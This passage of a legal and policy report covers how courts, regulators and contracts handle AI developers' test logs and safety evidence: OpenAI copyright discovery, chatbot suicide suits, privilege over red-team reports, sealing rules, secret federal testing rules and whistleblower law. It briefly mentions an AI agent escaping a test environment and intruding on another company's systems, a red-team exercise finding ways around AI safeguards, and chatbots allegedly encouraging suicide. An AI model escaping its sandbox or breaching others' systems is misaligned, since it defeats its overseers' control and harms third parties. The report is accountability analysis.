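Litigation is expensive. The New York Times has spent more than $28 million on its lawsuits against AI companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI faces sanctions bid as newspapers say ChatGPT was trained on* (2026). Lawyers for injured people usually work for a share of the damages, so they look for serious harm they can prove. A near miss in a laboratory may therefore never lead to a lawsuit.

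### The OpenAI chat logs

The copyright cases against OpenAI show in unusual detail how judges treat an AI developer's internal data. Authors began suing OpenAI in the summer of 2023. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December, and other publishers followed. In April 2025 a judicial panel consolidated twelve of the cases before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, according to the law firm Sterne Kessler. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang handles disputes over evidence, and either side can ask Stein to overturn her orders.

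The plaintiffs want to know how much of their writing OpenAI used for training and how often ChatGPT reproduces it. The evidence consists of enormous logs and internal test results that only OpenAI can easily search, so it resembles safety test data even though the questions aren't about safety. OpenAI made the training data available on laptops in a single, tightly controlled room in San Francisco. The publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) complain that OpenAI refused to install some of their software there, shut down searches and erased results from one machine.

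The dispute over ChatGPT's logs took longer. The publishers first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations, then asked for 120 million, and finally accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. In October 2025 OpenAI said it would search the sample and hand over only the conversations involving the plaintiffs' works. The publishers called this a broken promise, while OpenAI said it had never agreed to give them the whole sample. On 7 November Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026.

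OpenAI objected mainly on the grounds of users' privacy. Its software removes names, contact details and identifying numbers, but OpenAI (2025) told Stein that private material such as someone's finances, immigration status or trading strategy would remain. Outsiders can also sometimes work out who wrote an anonymous record. After AOL released the searches of 650,000 unnamed users in 2006, two Times reporters identified one of them. OpenAI relied on *SEC v. Rajaratnam* (2010), in which a federal appeals court blocked the handover of thousands of wiretapped conversations because the trial judge had not limited it to relevant ones.

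Stein answered that the conversations in *Rajaratnam* came from secret and possibly illegal wiretaps, whereas ChatGPT's users had given theirs to OpenAI voluntarily. According to the legal blog Data Privacy and Security Insider, he agreed with Wang that three safeguards were enough: the sample was a tiny part of OpenAI's tens of billions of conversations, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order already limited the use of the evidence. The safeguards seem a better reason for the ruling than the users' consent, because people who asked ChatGPT about a medical problem hardly agreed to let a newspaper's experts read the exchange.

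OpenAI also argued that more than 99.99% of the conversations had no specific connection to the plaintiffs' works. The judges found them relevant anyway, because OpenAI claims fair use, an exception in copyright law, partly on the grounds that people mostly use ChatGPT for other things. Conversations unrelated to the works are evidence on that point.

OpenAI offered to do the searching itself, but Stein found that no case required a court to order the least burdensome method. Data Privacy and Security Insider points out that when one party controls the search tool, the other cannot check whether the results are complete. The same problem arises when a developer searches its own test logs for incidents.

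The publishers won the order but did not immediately get usable evidence. OpenAI delivered the sample in December after running an AI tool that made more than 19 billion redactions, about a thousand per conversation. Wang called the result unusable. According to the News Plaintiffs, a version with fewer redactions arrived on 22 January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence.

Later that month the publishers questioned Vincent Monaco, the employee OpenAI had chosen to testify about Project Giraffe, its internal work on how often its models reproduce copyrighted text. They then asked Wang for two more sets of conversations, one of 78 million and one of 10 million, and on 9 March she ordered OpenAI to produce both. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that these conversations date from before OpenAI added a filter against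 reproducing protected text, so they may show copying that the filter later stopped. Wang left the two sides to discuss the privacy protections.

She also found that OpenAI had not properly prepared Monaco, and that the pattern of objections and his answers had obstructed the questioning, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a website that follows AI copyright cases. MLex's *OpenAI witness wasn't prepared, will sit for extra deposition, US judge rules* (2026) reported that in April she gave the plaintiffs at least three and a half more hours to question him. The March order also covered parts of a journal kept by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The journal had come to light in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, and plaintiffs can ask for a specific piece of evidence once it has surfaced in another case.

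In May, after resisting for months, OpenAI told the publishers that the 78 million conversations had been on the inspection computer since April 2025. If so, the publishers had access to the data for a year without knowing what it was. Anyone who demands test logs would benefit from also demanding a clear index to them.

The publishers asked for sanctions in July 2026. They allege that OpenAI repeatedly told the court it couldn't readily search its data for their articles, even though the Giraffe team had already built tools to do so. They also say that OpenAI kept deleting logs after Wang ordered it in May 2025 to preserve them. They want the court to find that ChatGPT reproduced their work substantially and systematically, and to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample of 20 million.

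OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false". In August it told the court that it had neither violated the preservation order nor misrepresented its ability to search (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). It said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on discovery (MLex, 2026, *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'*). The publishers' account comes from a heavily redacted brief, and outsiders can't yet tell how much of it the evidence supports. But the dispute shows how much a court depends on what a developer's engineers tell it about the company's own systems.

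Internal messages can be as useful as logs. In September the court unsealed filings that quote Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as writing that publishers face an "existential threat" from OpenAI's products, according to Digiday's *Paywall violation 'eviscerates' fair use defense*. A similar message in a safety lawsuit might show that staff had warned about a test result that the company played down in its public documents. The documents quoted in the filings remain sealed or redacted, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft director called AI scraping 'the largest theft of labor'*, so the public has the quotations without most of their context.

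Most of OpenAI's privacy argument would not apply to safety test logs, which usually contain no customer's private conversations. The developer would be more likely to object that the logs contain attack methods or dangerous biological information, and a judge could respond by having the plaintiff's experts read them in a controlled room. The relevance requirement limits disclosure more, so a family suing over a chatbot's advice on suicide could obtain records of tests of how it handles such conversations, but probably not records of hacking tests.

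### Safety evidence in the injury and state lawsuits

Families who sue over deaths have the most direct claim to safety test data. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They found his ChatGPT conversations on his phone and allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm without stopping the conversations. In an amended complaint that October, they also alleged that OpenAI had cut short safety testing of GPT-4o and weakened its rules for conversations about suicide.

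Documents that could prove or disprove these claims include test results from before GPT-4o's release, earlier drafts of the rules, and messages about the release schedule. When the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Discovery could establish when it first knew this and whether it tested long conversations before release. OpenAI denies that it caused Adam's death. It says he broke its terms of use and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

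The defendant can demand evidence too. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had asked the Raines for a list of people who attended Adam's memorial service, and any photographs, videos and eulogies. A company might need to question friends about other causes of a boy's distress, but such requests are painful and may deter some families from suing.

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a service for talking to fictional characters, along with its founders and Google, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. A federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed in May 2025, which allowed fuller discovery. That September Garcia told a Senate hearing that she had still not been able to read her son's last messages, because Character.AI called them trade secrets. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with her and several other families,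 which ended the case before a public trial could examine how Character.AI had tested its product.

Discovery may be the only way for a plaintiff to get a user's conversations when the user was not the plaintiff's relative or left no accessible account. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* describes a suit by the estate of an 83-year-old Connecticut woman. The estate alleges that ChatGPT fed her son's delusions before he killed her and himself, and says that OpenAI declined to provide the full conversations.

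The eight states that sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 each filed in their own state courts. They allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable people at risk, according to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026). These allegations make the company's internal safety tests directly relevant, as in the FTC's investigation. Florida had filed a similar suit in June and has since asked for an injunction.

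The suits may also reach records of the testing incidents. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* reports that the states cite cybersecurity incidents involving AI as evidence of poor risk management. The states are also asking for limits on developing self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that the models are aligned with human values, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). OpenAI will probably argue that neither subject has much to do with harm to children. But if a judge lets those parts of a case go ahead, the state could request the July transcripts and the company's alignment tests.

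News reports on the state suits don't mention any court ordering OpenAI to produce test records or unsealing them. That is unsurprising, because the states filed less than two months ago and OpenAI can still ask the judges to dismiss the cases. The eight states could have used investigative subpoenas instead, as Alabama did. A lawsuit gives the states a judge who can settle disputes quickly, but it also lets OpenAI demand documents from them.

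### Legal privilege and the red-team report

Suppose a developer's agent escapes from its test environment and enters another company's systems. The developer hires an outside law firm, which hires a red team to find out what happened. The red team studies the original transcripts, runs new tests on the model and writes a report on the causes. The law firm then writes a memo on whether the developer must report the incident and whether it might be liable. The other company sues and requests the transcripts, the new test results, the report and the memo.

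A plaintiff would almost certainly get the original transcripts. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications with a lawyer but not the facts in them. An engineer who saw an AI agent leave its test environment has to say so under oath, even if he has already told the company's lawyer. Similarly, sending a log to a lawyer doesn't make it privileged. The developer could, however, withhold the legal memo.

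The red team's report falls in between, and the developer could make two arguments for withholding it. The first is that its lawyers needed technical experts to understand the incident well enough to give advice. Courts sometimes extend attorney-client privilege to such experts, but usually only when they act like interpreters, helping the lawyer understand what the client already knows. A red team that discovers new facts about a model does more than this.

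The other argument relies on the work-product rule, which protects documents that a party or its representatives prepare because they expect litigation. Courts have applied this rule to very similar reports about data breaches. In July 2019 the American bank Capital One announced that a hacker had obtained data about roughly 100 million people in the United States. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant, a security company, for help with such incidents. After the breach, the bank's law firm signed an agreement with Mandiant for the same kind of work under the lawyers' direction. The bank paid at first from a retainer that it had classed as a business expense, and it gave Mandiant's report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give the report to the customers who were suing it, because Mandiant would have written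 much the same document without the lawsuits.

In 2015, the retailer Target kept a report secret by running two investigations after a breach. One team did an ordinary investigation for the business, while another helped the lawyers prepare for the lawsuits. The court noted that the plaintiffs could learn how the breach had happened from other records. In 2021, the law firm Clark Hill claimed that it had also used two teams, but a judge found that only one had produced a real report on the attack. The firm had to hand over that report, which it had used for ordinary business purposes and shared with the FBI.

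The red-team report in the example looks more like Capital One's than Target's. A developer has to understand an escape in order to fix its model, whether or not anyone sues, and it may already have committed to investigating incidents in its published safety framework. Hiring the red team through a law firm wouldn't change this. The developer would have a much stronger privilege claim over a second, narrower report that helped its lawyers prepare for a particular case.

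Even when a work-product claim is valid, a judge can order a company to disclose factual material if the plaintiff has a substantial need for it and can't get the equivalent without undue hardship. That need would be much easier to show for an unreleased or withdrawn model, because plaintiffs can't run their own tests on it as they can on a model that is on sale. Courts almost never order a party to reveal its lawyers' opinions or strategy.

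In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), a California court considered whether plaintiffs, rather than a developer, had to disclose their tests of an AI model. Authors suing OpenAI had attached examples of ChatGPT summarising their books to their complaint, and OpenAI asked for every prompt that their lawyers had tried, including those that had not worked. The judge ordered the authors to disclose the prompts and outputs behind the examples. She let them withhold the unsuccessful ones because the lawyers' wording of the prompts revealed how they thought about the case, according to Akin's *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit* (2026).

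A developer could try to use the same reasoning. If its lawyers designed a thousand attacks on the model, it might disclose only the ones that failed and withhold the rest as opinion work product. The argument would be weaker if the red team had designed the attacks, because the attacks would reveal engineers' ideas more than lawyers'. A court should also be wary of letting a company prove its model is safe using only the tests it chooses to disclose. OpenAI could check the authors' claims by running its own prompts on ChatGPT, but a plaintiff can't do that with an unreleased model.

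A company can lose privilege by relying on privileged advice in its defence. OpenAI came close to losing it this way in a dispute over its deletion, before the lawsuits, of two sets of pirated books, Books1 and Books2. It said it had deleted them because it no longer used them, but claimed privilege over its lawyers' messages about the reasons. In November 2025 Wang ruled that OpenAI had given up the privilege by disclosing one of its reasons, by changing its position, and by putting its good faith at issue when it denied that any infringement was wilful.

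Stein reversed her on 6 February 2026. He held that OpenAI's statement about no longer using the books did not reveal legal advice, and that its position on privilege had been clumsily worded but consistent. Sterne Kessler explains that denying wilful conduct is also different from claiming a good-faith belief that the conduct was legal. OpenAI kept its lawyers' messages secret, but it had to tell the court that it would not present evidence about its state of mind at trial.

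A developer might face a similar choice if it relied on SB 53's good-faith exemption to defend a misleading statement. It could explain what its engineers believed about the model and still protect its legal advice. But if it argued that its lawyers had approved the statement, it would probably have to disclose their advice.

Copying a lawyer into a conversation does not make it privileged. In October 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce most of a disputed set of Slack messages and emails because they were not legal advice, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025). Consulting a chatbot is even riskier. In February 2026 another New York judge, Jed Rakoff, ruled that a defendant's exchanges with Claude about his case were neither privileged nor work product, even though the defendant had later given them to his lawyers. Debevoise's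 *Judge Rakoff Issues Written Opinion that AI-Generated Documents Are Not Protected* (2026) explains that he ruled this way partly because Claude is not an attorney. If an engineer asks the company's own model whether the company was at fault for the escape, the plaintiff may be able to use that exchange as evidence.

Companies also commonly lose privilege by showing a privileged report to a regulator. Most federal appeals courts don't let a company withhold a document from private plaintiffs after voluntarily sharing it with an agency. A developer that wants to cooperate with the FTC therefore has a reason to send raw logs and a factual account, but not its lawyers' analysis.

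Privilege can also make safety investigations worse. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods found in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023) that lawyers often discourage breach investigators from writing down their findings or recommendations, and limit who can read them. An AI company that followed the same advice might keep its own safety team from learning why a model had escaped. Regulators could reduce this risk by requiring a factual report after every serious incident, which would give lawyers less influence over whether one is written.

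Some companies have asked courts for a "self-critical analysis" privilege, which would protect candid internal reviews even when no lawyer took part. The idea comes from *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), in which a federal court protected a hospital's reviews of its doctors' work. Supporters argue that staff will be less frank if a plaintiff may read what they write. Federal appeals courts have been unenthusiastic about the privilege. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court refused to protect a shipping company's routine safety reviews, partly because companies already have good reasons to look for hazards before someone gets hurt. An AI developer could expect little protection from this privilege for its routine tests. Legislators can create narrower protection, as Congress has done for some patient safety reports and as Representative Moran's bill would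 do for AI incident reports.

The legal memo would have less protection from the European Commission if the developer's own legal department had written it, because the Commission could probably demand it under the *Akzo Nobel* rule on in-house lawyers. If the Commission compelled the developer to hand over the memo and the developer objected, the developer could usually still claim privilege for it in an American court afterwards.

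### The European Union's new Product Liability Directive

Courts in most EU countries have traditionally given plaintiffs much less access to an opponent's files than American courts have. A new Product Liability Directive changes this for people harmed by defective products. Member states must apply it to products that come on to the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data not used for work.

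The claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. Judges must take trade secrets into account and can restrict who sees them, but secrecy is not an automatic reason to refuse disclosure. They can also require a party to present evidence in an easily accessible and understandable way, which could help a claimant who would otherwise receive millions of unexplained transcripts. The defendant can ask for evidence from the claimant too.

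If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the defendant can try to rebut the presumption. An American judge may impose a similar penalty on a company that disobeys an order, as the publishers want in OpenAI's case, but doesn't have to. Under the directive, the claimant still has to prove the harm and normally the causal link, although courts can presume the link too in some cases, for instance when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

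For example, parents in France might sue over a chatbot that a company releases in 2027. If their child's conversations made the claim plausible, they could request the company's tests of how the chatbot responds to suicidal users. The company would want to show reassuring results, but if they were very bad, it might prefer to withhold them, accept the presumption and pay, because other families and regulators could learn from them. The rule would then compensate the parents without making the company disclose the tests.

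European claimants can also ask a federal court in the United States for evidence from a company there. In *Intel v. AMD* (2004), the Supreme Court held that the statute allowing these requests could even cover documents for a competition case before the European Commission. But judges may refuse such requests, and the lower court refused AMD's after the Commission said it did not want the documents.

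The new directive will be of little use for incidents that occur during testing, such as the Hugging Face intrusion. Only individuals can claim under it, and it doesn't cover property used only for work. A company hacked by an AI agent would have to sue under ordinary national law, without the directive's right to evidence or its presumption of defect.

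## Secrecy after disclosure: protective orders, confidentiality contracts and gag clauses

A plaintiff who obtains a developer's test report usually can't publish it. Officials who obtain the report also face limits on sharing it, and employees and evaluators who already knew the results have often signed contracts not to disclose them.

### Protective orders and sealed records

In an American lawsuit, the parties may publish what they learn in discovery unless a judge forbids it. When the evidence is sensitive, judges usually issue a protective order that limits who may see it and how they may use it. Rule 26 allows such an order for "good cause" and mentions trade secrets and confidential research. In large cases, the two sides normally draft the order together, and the judge signs it before they have exchanged many documents. Each side then decides which of its own documents to mark as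 confidential.

Many protective orders set two levels of secrecy. Plaintiffs, their lawyers and their experts can read documents stamped "confidential". Documents stamped "attorneys' eyes only" go to the outside lawyers, and to experts only after the company has had a chance to object to them. Parents suing over a child's death might never read the test results on which their lawyer bases the case. Recipients may use the evidence only for that lawsuit and usually have to return or destroy it afterwards. They can challenge a stamp, and the company must then justify it to the judge, but few lawyers have time to contest thousands of documents.

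The Supreme Court upheld a protective order in *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984). The leader of a religious group had sued the newspaper, which used discovery to get information about the group's donors. The Court held that a judge could stop the paper from publishing that information, partly because the paper had obtained it only through the court's procedures. The paper could still publish the same facts if it learned them some other way.

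The public has a stronger claim to a document once a lawyer files it with the court. Court records are open by default, and a judge needs a specific reason to seal one, or close it to the public. In *Center for Auto Safety v. Chrysler* (2016), a case about an alleged defect in cars' power systems, the federal appeals court that covers California required "compelling reasons" to seal documents filed with any motion closely connected to the merits. A test report attached to a request for an injunction is therefore much more likely to become public than one that is never filed.

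Judges don't always apply these standards strictly. In 2019 Reuters examined 115 of the largest product-defect cases in the federal courts and found that judges had sealed evidence about public health and safety in about half of them, usually without explaining why.

Most lawsuits end in a settlement, and the company can make silence a condition of payment. Often no judge has to approve or even read the deal. The protective order normally stays in force too, so the next plaintiff has to demand the same documents again.

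General Motors' faulty ignition switches show how much such secrecy can matter. In 2010 Brooke Melton died in a crash after the switch in her Chevrolet Cobalt slipped out of position and cut the engine. Her parents sued. Their expert compared her switch with a newer one and found that GM had changed the design without changing the part number, which had made the defect very hard to trace. In April 2013 the family's lawyer asked the engineer responsible about the change, and he denied under oath that he had approved one. GM settled confidentially in September and began recalling cars in February 2014. It eventually recalled 2.6 million for the defect, and its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

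The lawsuit did some good even in secret, because the expert's finding helped push GM to look at the switch again. But other owners kept driving the cars for ten months after the engineer testified.

Secrecy orders and the choices of plaintiffs' lawyers both kept evidence about Firestone's tyres hidden. In August 2000 the company recalled about 6.5 million tyres whose treads could peel off at speed, mostly on Ford Explorers. Federal regulators eventually received reports of 271 deaths. Victims had been suing since the early 1990s, but protective orders and confidential settlements had concealed much of the evidence. The New York Times reported in 2001 that a group of plaintiffs' lawyers had noticed the pattern by 1996 and chosen not to tell the regulator, because they feared that an inconclusive federal investigation would hurt their clients' cases. Permission to share evidence would not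 have removed their reason for withholding it.

### Sunshine rules and the case for secrecy

Some states have "sunshine" rules that limit secrecy about dangerous products. A 1990 Florida law forbids judges to issue orders that conceal a "public hazard" and makes contracts that conceal one unenforceable. In the same year, Texas adopted a court rule that presumes that even some unfiled evidence and settlements should be public if they bear on public health or safety. Members of Congress have repeatedly proposed a federal version, but none has become law. The legislature in California, where most of the leading American AI developers are based, rejected a similar bill on dangerous products in 2022.

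Florida's rule would help more with chatbots than with testing incidents. It defines a public hazard as something that "has caused and is likely to cause injury". An agent that escaped from a test and injured nobody probably would not meet that definition. A chatbot that encouraged a suicide could, so the rule may matter in Florida's own suit against OpenAI if the case stays in state court.

A more modest solution is to let litigants show evidence to the authorities while keeping it from everyone else. In 2016 the federal car-safety regulator recommended that every protective order and settlement in a vehicle case include a clause allowing this. An equivalent clause could be written for AI, so that nothing in the order would prevent a party from giving evidence of a safety risk to the attorney general, the FTC or the AI Office. A plaintiff's lawyer can ask for this at the start of a case,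 when the company wants an order quickly and has less reason to fight over one sentence. Plaintiffs may later trade this right for a larger settlement, so it is safer to have the clause in the judge's order as well.

Companies can fairly argue that if every document they produced could become public, they would contest each request, and judges would have to review documents one at a time. A protective order lets a company hand over a large batch quickly and dispute the few documents that matter later. The order in the copyright cases was one of Judge Stein's reasons for making OpenAI produce 20 million conversations.

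Protective orders work only if courts punish leaks. In 2006 an expert witness in litigation over Zyprexa, an antipsychotic drug made by Eli Lilly, helped a lawyer in Alaska obtain the company's confidential documents through a subpoena in an unrelated case. The lawyer passed them to The New York Times, which reported that Lilly had played down the drug's links to weight gain and high blood sugar. A federal judge ordered the return of the documents, and the expert later paid Lilly $100,000. Patients benefited from knowing about the side effects, but such a leak gives a company good reason to resist the next request for disclosure. A clause allowing evidence to be shared with regulators would have provided a lawful way to report the risks.

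Judges rarely impose gag orders, which forbid the parties, their lawyers or witnesses to discuss a case, even using information they already had. In 2018 a federal judge in North Carolina imposed one in lawsuits over the smell from industrial hog farms. The appeals court overturned it because courts may restrict speech in advance only when there is a serious threat to a fair trial and no milder remedy would work. OpenAI would therefore have great difficulty stopping a family from describing the conversations they found on their son's phone, though it could keep them from publishing the company's internal tests.

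### What officials may release

Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal official who discloses confidential business information without legal authority faces up to a year in prison and dismissal. Nobody can use the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, to obtain what a company gave the FTC in response to a civil investigative demand or voluntarily in place of one. The FTC can give such material to a congressional committee, but it must notify the company. Otherwise, the public will probably see the records that OpenAI and Anthropic produce only if the agency sues or quotes them in a settlement.

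Other agencies can rely on the Act's fourth exemption, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from outside the government. For decades, when a company had been required to submit information, courts generally applied the exemption only if publication would cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information in future. The Supreme Court rejected the competitive-harm requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case about a South Dakota newspaper's request for the amount each shop received in food-stamp payments. The Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same.

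A developer can easily meet that standard for its test logs, even if a competitor would learn nothing from them. A 2016 amendment also requires an agency to reasonably foresee harm from disclosure before withholding a record, but judges disagree about how much this adds. The exemption applies less readily to the government's own tests. If federal staff run an evaluation and write up the results, their conclusions aren't information "obtained from a person", although the report may contain some company secrets that the agency would have to remove.

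Officials can also decide not to publish assessments. By May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had completed more than 40 model assessments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that in June White House officials told the centre to stop publishing them while they put a new executive order into effect, though the centre kept testing.

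In October 2024, about 40 researchers found 139 new ways around the safeguards of several AI systems in an exercise run by a federal standards agency. The agency never released the finished report. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* cites people who said officials wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. Company representatives had attended the exercise, so the companies could learn about weaknesses that stayed hidden from their customers.

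### The lawsuit over the government's testing rules

The government has also kept its rules for reviewing frontier models secret. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, called for a voluntary system giving the government access to models with advanced hacking abilities before their release. The tests that decide which models qualify are classified, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the final decision. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objects that even a model's developers may not learn the result if they lack security clearances.

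The White House said it had finished the framework on 1 August, but released only a general description. Companies are expected to submit their strongest models 30 days before release, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. On 7 August the non-profit Protect Democracy requested the text of the framework and records about who takes part and what legal authority supports it. It sued four agencies in federal court in Washington on 1 September. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, presents the group's argument that the executive branch is choosing which companies may release products and which customers get early access, with no legislation to support it.

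Protect Democracy narrowed its request in mid-September, and the two sides reached an agreement that month, but the government then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Its letter of 30 October came with a list of what it was withholding, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises. The agencies had found 30 records totalling 60 pages, and refused to release any part of them:

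- a seven-page document setting out the voluntary framework;
- a seven-page draft of an executive order, which the government identified as the record about its legal authority;
- 28 messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release.

The government cites national security, a 2015 law about sharing cybersecurity information, and its right to keep internal deliberations and legal advice private to justify withholding the framework. It also claims commercial confidentiality for the list of partners, because officials drew the names from companies' customer lists. That claim looks strong after *Argus Leader* if the companies normally keep those lists private.

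The claim about deliberations is weaker for a framework already in use, because agencies can't normally treat rules they apply in practice as internal discussion. But that argument wouldn't defeat a valid national security claim, and judges rarely overrule officials on what is dangerous to release. Protect Democracy's best chance may be to ask whether the government properly classified the whole document, since the national security exemption covers only classified information. In September a White House spokesperson defended the secrecy by saying, "Just because things are unclassified, that doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them", as quoted in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. By early November no court had ruled on the government's grounds.

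Some secrecy is sensible. A published set of hacking tests would help developers train models to pass them, and could show foreign governments which attacks American agencies can detect. Semafor adds that the reviews may be most useful as early warning of new hacking abilities, which a government would want to keep private. These reasons apply to the test questions and results, but they don't explain why the public can't know how long a review takes, who decides, or whether a company can appeal.

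### Contracts that forbid people to speak

Developers also use contracts to control what people say about their tests. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and to keep the promise secret. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said the shares at stake made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Within days OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's earned shares, and it released former employees from the promise unless the promise was mutual.

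A non-disparagement clause like this one covers more than a normal duty of confidentiality does. An engineer bound only by confidentiality can still say in public that a company releases its models too quickly, which a former employee could not safely do under OpenAI's old terms.

Evaluators sign confidentiality agreements in return for access to unreleased models, and the developer often sees their report before publication. Checking a draft for trade secrets or dangerous details is reasonable, but a right to approve the report is more troubling because the developer could use it to delay or suppress a bad result. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its published account. That disclosure was useful because readers could allow for the condition.

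Neither kind of contract defeats a subpoena. A contract binds the people who signed it, and they can't use it to cancel a legal duty to give evidence. Courts also refuse to enforce promises that would obstruct law enforcement. In *EEOC v. Astra USA* (1996), a drug company had settled with employees who complained of sexual harassment, on condition that they not help the federal agency investigating the harassment. An appeals court upheld an order barring the company from enforcing that condition.

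Most confidentiality agreements permit disclosure when the law compels it. They usually require the party that receives the demand to warn the other party, so that it can object or ask for a protective order. If the FTC demanded METR's records on OpenAI or Anthropic, METR would probably have to notify the developer and then comply. METR would have less protection if it sent the same records uninvited, because the developer could sue for breach of contract, so an evaluator that wants to share information with a regulator may prefer to be subpoenaed.

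Employees and contractors who volunteer information have some protection under federal law. Since 2016, nobody can be liable under trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) goes further. It forbids anyone to impede a person from telling the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements broke this rule. The rule covers both private and listed companies, but it protects only reports about possible securities violations. It would protect an employee who told the SEC that a developer had misled its investors about a failed safety test, but perhaps not one who reported only the failed test.

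California's SB 53 partly fills this gap by barring frontier developers from using a contract or policy to stop certain employees from reporting a catastrophic risk or a violation of the Act, and from punishing them for reporting. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, or that the company has broken the Act. Employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

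These protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who came across an alarming log would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected legal violations. METR's staff would not qualify under SB 53 because they don't work for the developer. Nor would anyone who went to a journalist. The EU's whistleblower rules are broader. Since August 2026 they have protected people, including contractors, who report breaches of the AI Act, and in some circumstances they protect people who go public.

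The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley and a bipartisan group introduced in May 2025, would give workers similar rights nationwide. It would cover employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law, a security weakness that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to the public. They could report to regulators, Congress or their managers. Someone who lost a job for reporting could get it back with double the lost pay, and a contract could not waive these rights. The danger could be smaller than the catastrophic risk SB 53 requires, so a report about an incident like the Hugging Face intrusion would have a much better chance of protection. Like the House bills on incident reporting, the bill will lapse in January if it hasn't passed.

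### When the government asks for silence

In the autumn of 2026 the pressure for secrecy came from the government. While testing unreleased models, OpenAI and Anthropic had separately discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and reported them to federal officials. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), Google had also told officials about faster-than-expected progress on the relevant mathematics. None of the companies had broken internet encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

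The New York Times reported in early December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Any further work would be done by a small, separate team that coordinated closely with the agency, according to *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* (Cornelißen, 2026). The NSA had itself spent months using AI to examine cryptographic standards and kept the results secret. Officials reportedly feared that China might steal the companies' work.

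On 2 December the NSA announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some encryption systems. It urged organisations to switch to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. The agency warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to read later, according to WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*.

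OpenAI and Anthropic published a joint statement three days later. They said they had consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when, had restricted access to the findings, and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They said they were also strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. But the statement did not mention a request to pause. In it, the companies defended testing models for these abilities before release, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses.

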